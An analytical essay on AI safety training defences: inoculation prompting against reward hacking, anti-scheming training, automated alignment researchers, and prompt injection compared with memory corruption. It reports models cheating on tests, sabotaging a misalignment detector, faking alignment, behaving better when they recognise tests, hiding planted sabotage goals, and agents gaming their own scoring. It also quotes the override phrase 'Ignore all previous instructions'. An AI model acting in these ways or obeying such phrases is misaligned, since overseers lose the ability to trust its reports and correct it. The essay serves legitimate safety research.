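Language models learn to program partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes code, an automatic test scores it, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score. If the test has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence that learning to cheat in training can lead to much worse behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment. The researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to do this. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study,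 it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

Anthropic first tried the standard remedy of training the model on human ratings of its answers. This safety training used chat-like prompts, and afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but not when programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that up to 70 percent of the misalignment remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks by itself.

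Inoculation prompting worked better. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) had described it a month earlier. To stop a model from picking up a bad behaviour, the trainer adds a request for that behaviour to the training prompts and removes it after training. For instance, to prevent cheating, the trainer asks for code that passes the given tests and fails on other inputs. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally protected better, though Anthropic adds that this relationship is noisy and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

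In Anthropic's experiment, the prompt told the model that reward hacking was allowed. The model still cheated, but its other misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Strict warnings against cheating made the misalignment worse. The theory is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. Anthropic already uses this method in training Claude, to limit the harm from loopholes it has not noticed.

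Like a stack canary, inoculation lets the original fault happen and tries to stop what follows. The trainer doesn't need a list of the loopholes or of the harmful behaviours they might lead to. The training involved only programming, and the tests covered other kinds of misbehaviour, so inoculation defends against a class of misalignment, the kind that spreads from reward hacking.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result with an open 70-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that honest solutions failed. They then checked whether it would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, and ran a broader automated audit. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but with an inoculation prompt they scored about the same as models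 that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

A prompt protects only the training run that includes it. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to inoculate a model in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model showed this belief on every test, speaking well of reward hacking, defending that view in debate and judging its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than unprotected models, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the unprotected models.

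A related approach did better. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that early preparation on several kinds of unsafe behaviour reduced misalignment after training on risky advice. Misalignment fell from 49 to 21 percent on closely related tests and from 41 to 17 percent on more distant ones. Preparation on misuse or rogue behaviour alone also gave some protection against risky advice, an adjacent kind of fault. Ordinary inoculation prompting was better on the closely related tests and about equal on the more distant ones.

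### Triggers that inoculation leaves behind

Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. In one experiment they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Asked for its name in the format of the 90 examples, the model answered "Hitler" 31 percent of the time.

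The researchers then trained ten more models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1 percent of answers. With it, the rate was close to 100 percent in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Some of those nine also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. After training with a differently worded inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour, so the size of this problem is hard to predict.

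Diluting the bad examples with good ones has a similar weakness. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions even when 90 percent of its training examples were insecure code, but it gave them 25 percent of the time when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code. The remaining misalignment resembles the hidden triggers of the sleeper agents, except that nobody planted it, so testers may not know what to look for.

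These experiments were small and mostly trained models on answers that other models had written. Anthropic's model learned from its own answers and wrote out its reasoning, both of which seem to reduce misalignment. Training GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions reduced misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. In another model, including the reasoning reduced it from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Claude therefore probably has less remaining misalignment than these models, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself.

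*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries to remove the trigger that inoculation prompting leaves behind. It trains the model to respond to inputs containing the inoculation prompt as it would if the prompt were absent. Because this patches one known trigger, the study also tests paraphrases and other prompts.

### Training against scheming

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on the broader target of scheming. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Current models seldom do this in a sustained way, so the researchers instead measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

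*Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), by Apollo Research head Marius Hobbhahn, describes training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on a short set of principles. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and others require the model to report violations and to refuse a task it cannot do openly.

1. The researchers gave the model the principles along with each task, and kept the responses in which it both behaved well and cited the principles in its reasoning.
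2. They trained the model on those responses with the principles removed from the prompt.
3. They continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's actions and ignored its reasoning, so as not to teach it to write reasoning that merely looked good.

The training tasks covered a single kind of covert action. Each gave the model a job and a rule that made the job impossible, then rewarded it for refusing openly instead of secretly breaking the rule. To discourage the model from refusing everything, training also included nearly identical tasks that it could complete honestly.

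The tests were much more varied. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers built independently with different methods. The evaluations covered behaviours such as sabotage, reward hacking and sandbagging. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. People read the reasoning behind every suspected case and counted only unambiguous ones. Hobbhahn thinks a looser standard might double the figures, but that would leave the size of the improvement much the same.

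This is good evidence that training on one behaviour can reduce others. The gain was smaller on conversations that resembled real use, where deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI cautions that the two results are not directly comparable because it measured them differently, and it does not fully understand the gap.

One possible reason is that the models recognised the tests. A model that learned to be honest only when a task looks like a test of honesty would score the same as one that learned to be honest in general. After the training, the share of samples in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent, and for o4-mini it rose from 0.9 to 5.5 percent. According to Hobbhahn, deleting such remarks from o3's reasoning raised its rate of covert actions from about 13 to 24 percent, and inserting them into other samples lowered the rate from about 24 to 18 percent.

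Stated recognition of tests cannot explain most of the improvement. In o3, it rose by 2.2 percentage points while covert actions fell by 12.6. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and nobody measured that. Recognition also increases without anti-scheming training. It rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an ordinary OpenAI training run aimed at capabilities. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Hobbhahn argued that developers can patch specific behaviours, but that models' ability to recognise tests may be improving faster than researchers' ability to test them.

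The researchers ran two further experiments to test how well the training holds. In the first, they taught o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor and then applied the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, and the model sometimes announced its sabotage instead of hiding it. Deliberate probing still produced cases of covert sabotage. In the second, they followed the anti-scheming training with training on coding tasks that used over 100 times as much computation. Covert actions rose only from 0.3 to 0.8 percent.

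No model was trained or instructed to resist the anti-scheming training. Hobbhahn calls this the easy case, and a model that already recognised that it was being trained not to scheme would be a harder one.

### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could develop training defences by themselves. They chose ten known failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

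An agent read the literature and its colleagues' results, proposed a method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks for that failure. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

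A rise from 0.40 to 0.70 therefore counts as 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or one half. The program combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. For example, fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40. If a method fails to improve one of the benchmarks, it scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

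The leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all conditions of an automated audit that used free conversation. The gains did not generalise when agents optimised only one benchmark.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 in model fees, less than the $150 one researcher was paid for an hour, but this excludes the cost of the computers used for training.

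The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them, so their advantage probably comes more from fast trial and error than from better first ideas.

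Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reports as a success.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples, this early version scored 65 percent on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The search had been optimising scores on this kind of audit, so the result is weaker evidence of the model's alignment in general.

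The three studies held back different things:

| Defence | What the designers trained on or optimised | What the tests added |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Cheating on programming tasks | Sabotage, deception and other misbehaviour |
| Anti-scheming training | One kind of secret rule-breaking | Other kinds of covert action in 26 evaluations |
| Automated researchers | Several benchmarks for a known failure | Another benchmark, audits and larger models for the same failure |

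Only the first two tested whether a defence also works against a different kind of misbehaviour. The automated researchers produce something closer to a very good patch, which covers a whole named failure instead of a single example of it.

### Prompt injection and memory corruption

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, are pessimistic about defences of this kind. They compare memory corruption with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Developers put a model's standing instructions in a system prompt, and the user's text follows in the same stream. The model has no strict boundary between the two, so input can act as a command, much as input that overflows a buffer can act as code.

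The main example Williams-King and colleagues give is the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", which they say could override the system prompt of OpenAI's leading models from September 2022 to July 2024. When developers block one phrasing, attackers find another, for example by translating a forbidden request into a different language. A blogger may come up with a new attack in an afternoon, but defending against it takes research and retraining. Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until designers build the boundary in from the start.

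The diagnosis is convincing, but the history of memory protection only partly supports the prediction. They write that no effective memory defence has withstood further scrutiny from attackers, which is true if "effective" means unbreakable. But canaries and non-executable memory, though breakable, made the most common attack rare. Separating code from data did not end attacks, because attackers could reuse code already in the program. Similarly, a model that never obeyed instructions in a document could still act on false facts in it.

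Nicholas Carlini, who later found the FreeBSD overflow with Claude, gave alignment researchers a similar warning in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He described attempts to protect programs that recognise images. An attacker can change a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no difference, but the program labels it guacamole with 99 percent confidence. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years, but by his account the best defences improved until about 2020 and then hardly at all.

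Many published defences failed as soon as somebody designed an attack for them. Carlini broke one from a leading security conference. The defended image classifier was right on 92 percent of ordinary images, and its accuracy rose when the defence's designers attacked it, which should have made them suspicious. Their attack adjusted the image in the direction that should increase the classifier's error. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

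He expects language models to be harder still. An image defence has a precise goal and a standard method of attack, so he can usually tell within two days whether it works. Nobody can write a formula for "never explains how to build a bomb", and he knew of no reliable way to check whether a defence ensured it.

Few people have tried to break the three training defences in this way. Apollo Research probed its hidden-goal model, and Dubiński and colleagues looked for triggers in inoculated models. Both found failures that the standard tests had missed.

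Carlini argues for testing models against attackers because if a determined attacker cannot make a model misbehave, chance will not do it either. But a model that misbehaves only after an elaborate attack may never do so in ordinary use. The record on images therefore probably overstates how hard it is to prevent misalignment that no attacker is trying to cause. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that do not require solving adversarial robustness.

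### Whether the attacks share a few steps

Canaries, non-executable memory and ASLR could each stop many different attacks because those attacks had steps in common. Inoculation prompting is the best sign that a training defence could similarly cover many kinds of misalignment in AI. Adding one instruction reduced sabotage, deception and harmful goals together, which suggests they all depended on the same learned association.

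The automated researchers' results, by contrast, suggest that misalignment may be a collection of unrelated faults, which may have no shared step to block. Their methods differed from failure to failure. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own truthful answers, while for power seeking, 95 percent trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. But the agents usually worked on one failure at a time and followed the main literature on it, so the differences may come from the literature. Other agents worked on all ten failures at once in two larger models and reduced them together.

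Apollo Research lists three requirements for scheming: a misaligned goal, consistent pursuit of it, and enough awareness of the situation to act on it. Removing any one should prevent scheming. But these requirements come from a definition, not from a known mechanism like the conditions for an overflow attack, so a developer can't tell from them where to intervene. Ordinary training also seems to strengthen the model's awareness of its situation.

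It may be too early to see the common steps. *Security Mindset*, an essay by a security tester, describes a client whose website had the same flaw every year because its programmers kept writing filters for the latest attack. The software industry needed many examples of the flaw before people understood that the general fix was to encode text properly before displaying it.

### Whether anyone can tell that a defence worked

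An exploit has clearly succeeded when the attacker gets a root shell, but it is harder to tell whether a training defence has worked. A model that stops misbehaving may have become honest or may have become better at hiding its misbehaviour, and OpenAI points out that the two look the same from outside. The models in *Shallow Beliefs* passed every test of the belief that was supposed to protect them. On a pessimistic reading, good results for a training defence are therefore very weak evidence that it works.

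A blocked exploit could also be ambiguous, and Cowan and colleagues resolved this by adjusting the exploits and trying again. AI researchers can similarly edit a model's reasoning to see whether recognising a test changes its behaviour, plant a goal and check whether it survives the training, or put an inoculation prompt back.

The first of these methods works only while people can read the model's reasoning and it reflects what the model does. OpenAI warns that rewarding or punishing the reasoning during training could destroy this. The reasoning was already hard to read in 2025. Hobbhahn describes odd private vocabulary in o3's reasoning and one transcript as long as *Macbeth*.

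### Whether the defence needs to know the fault

Anti-scheming training comes closest to StackGuard's success with Samba and wwwcount, since it reduced sabotage and sandbagging even though the model wasn't trained on either. Inoculation needs somewhat more knowledge, because the trainer has to name the kind of misbehaviour, though not find each loophole. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work in which complex traits required specific prompts. The automated researchers need the most knowledge, because they can't work on a failure without a benchmark for it.

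A training defence that covers unseen cases of a known kind of misalignment meets the same standard as StackGuard, whose tests covered only a known kind of attack on unknown flaws. Such a defence still seems to leave developers exposed to any kind of failure they have not imagined.

Automation could also shorten the time between discovering a new kind of failure and having a remedy for it. Chen and colleagues suggest using the failures of earlier generations of AI to train a model that predicts those of the next, so that benchmarks exist in advance. For failures that nobody predicts, a fast remedy helps only if the first case is visible and does limited damage, as was true of the Morris worm. According to *Security Mindset*, the worst AI failures probably won't meet these conditions, and researchers will likely have to work from imagined examples instead of real ones.
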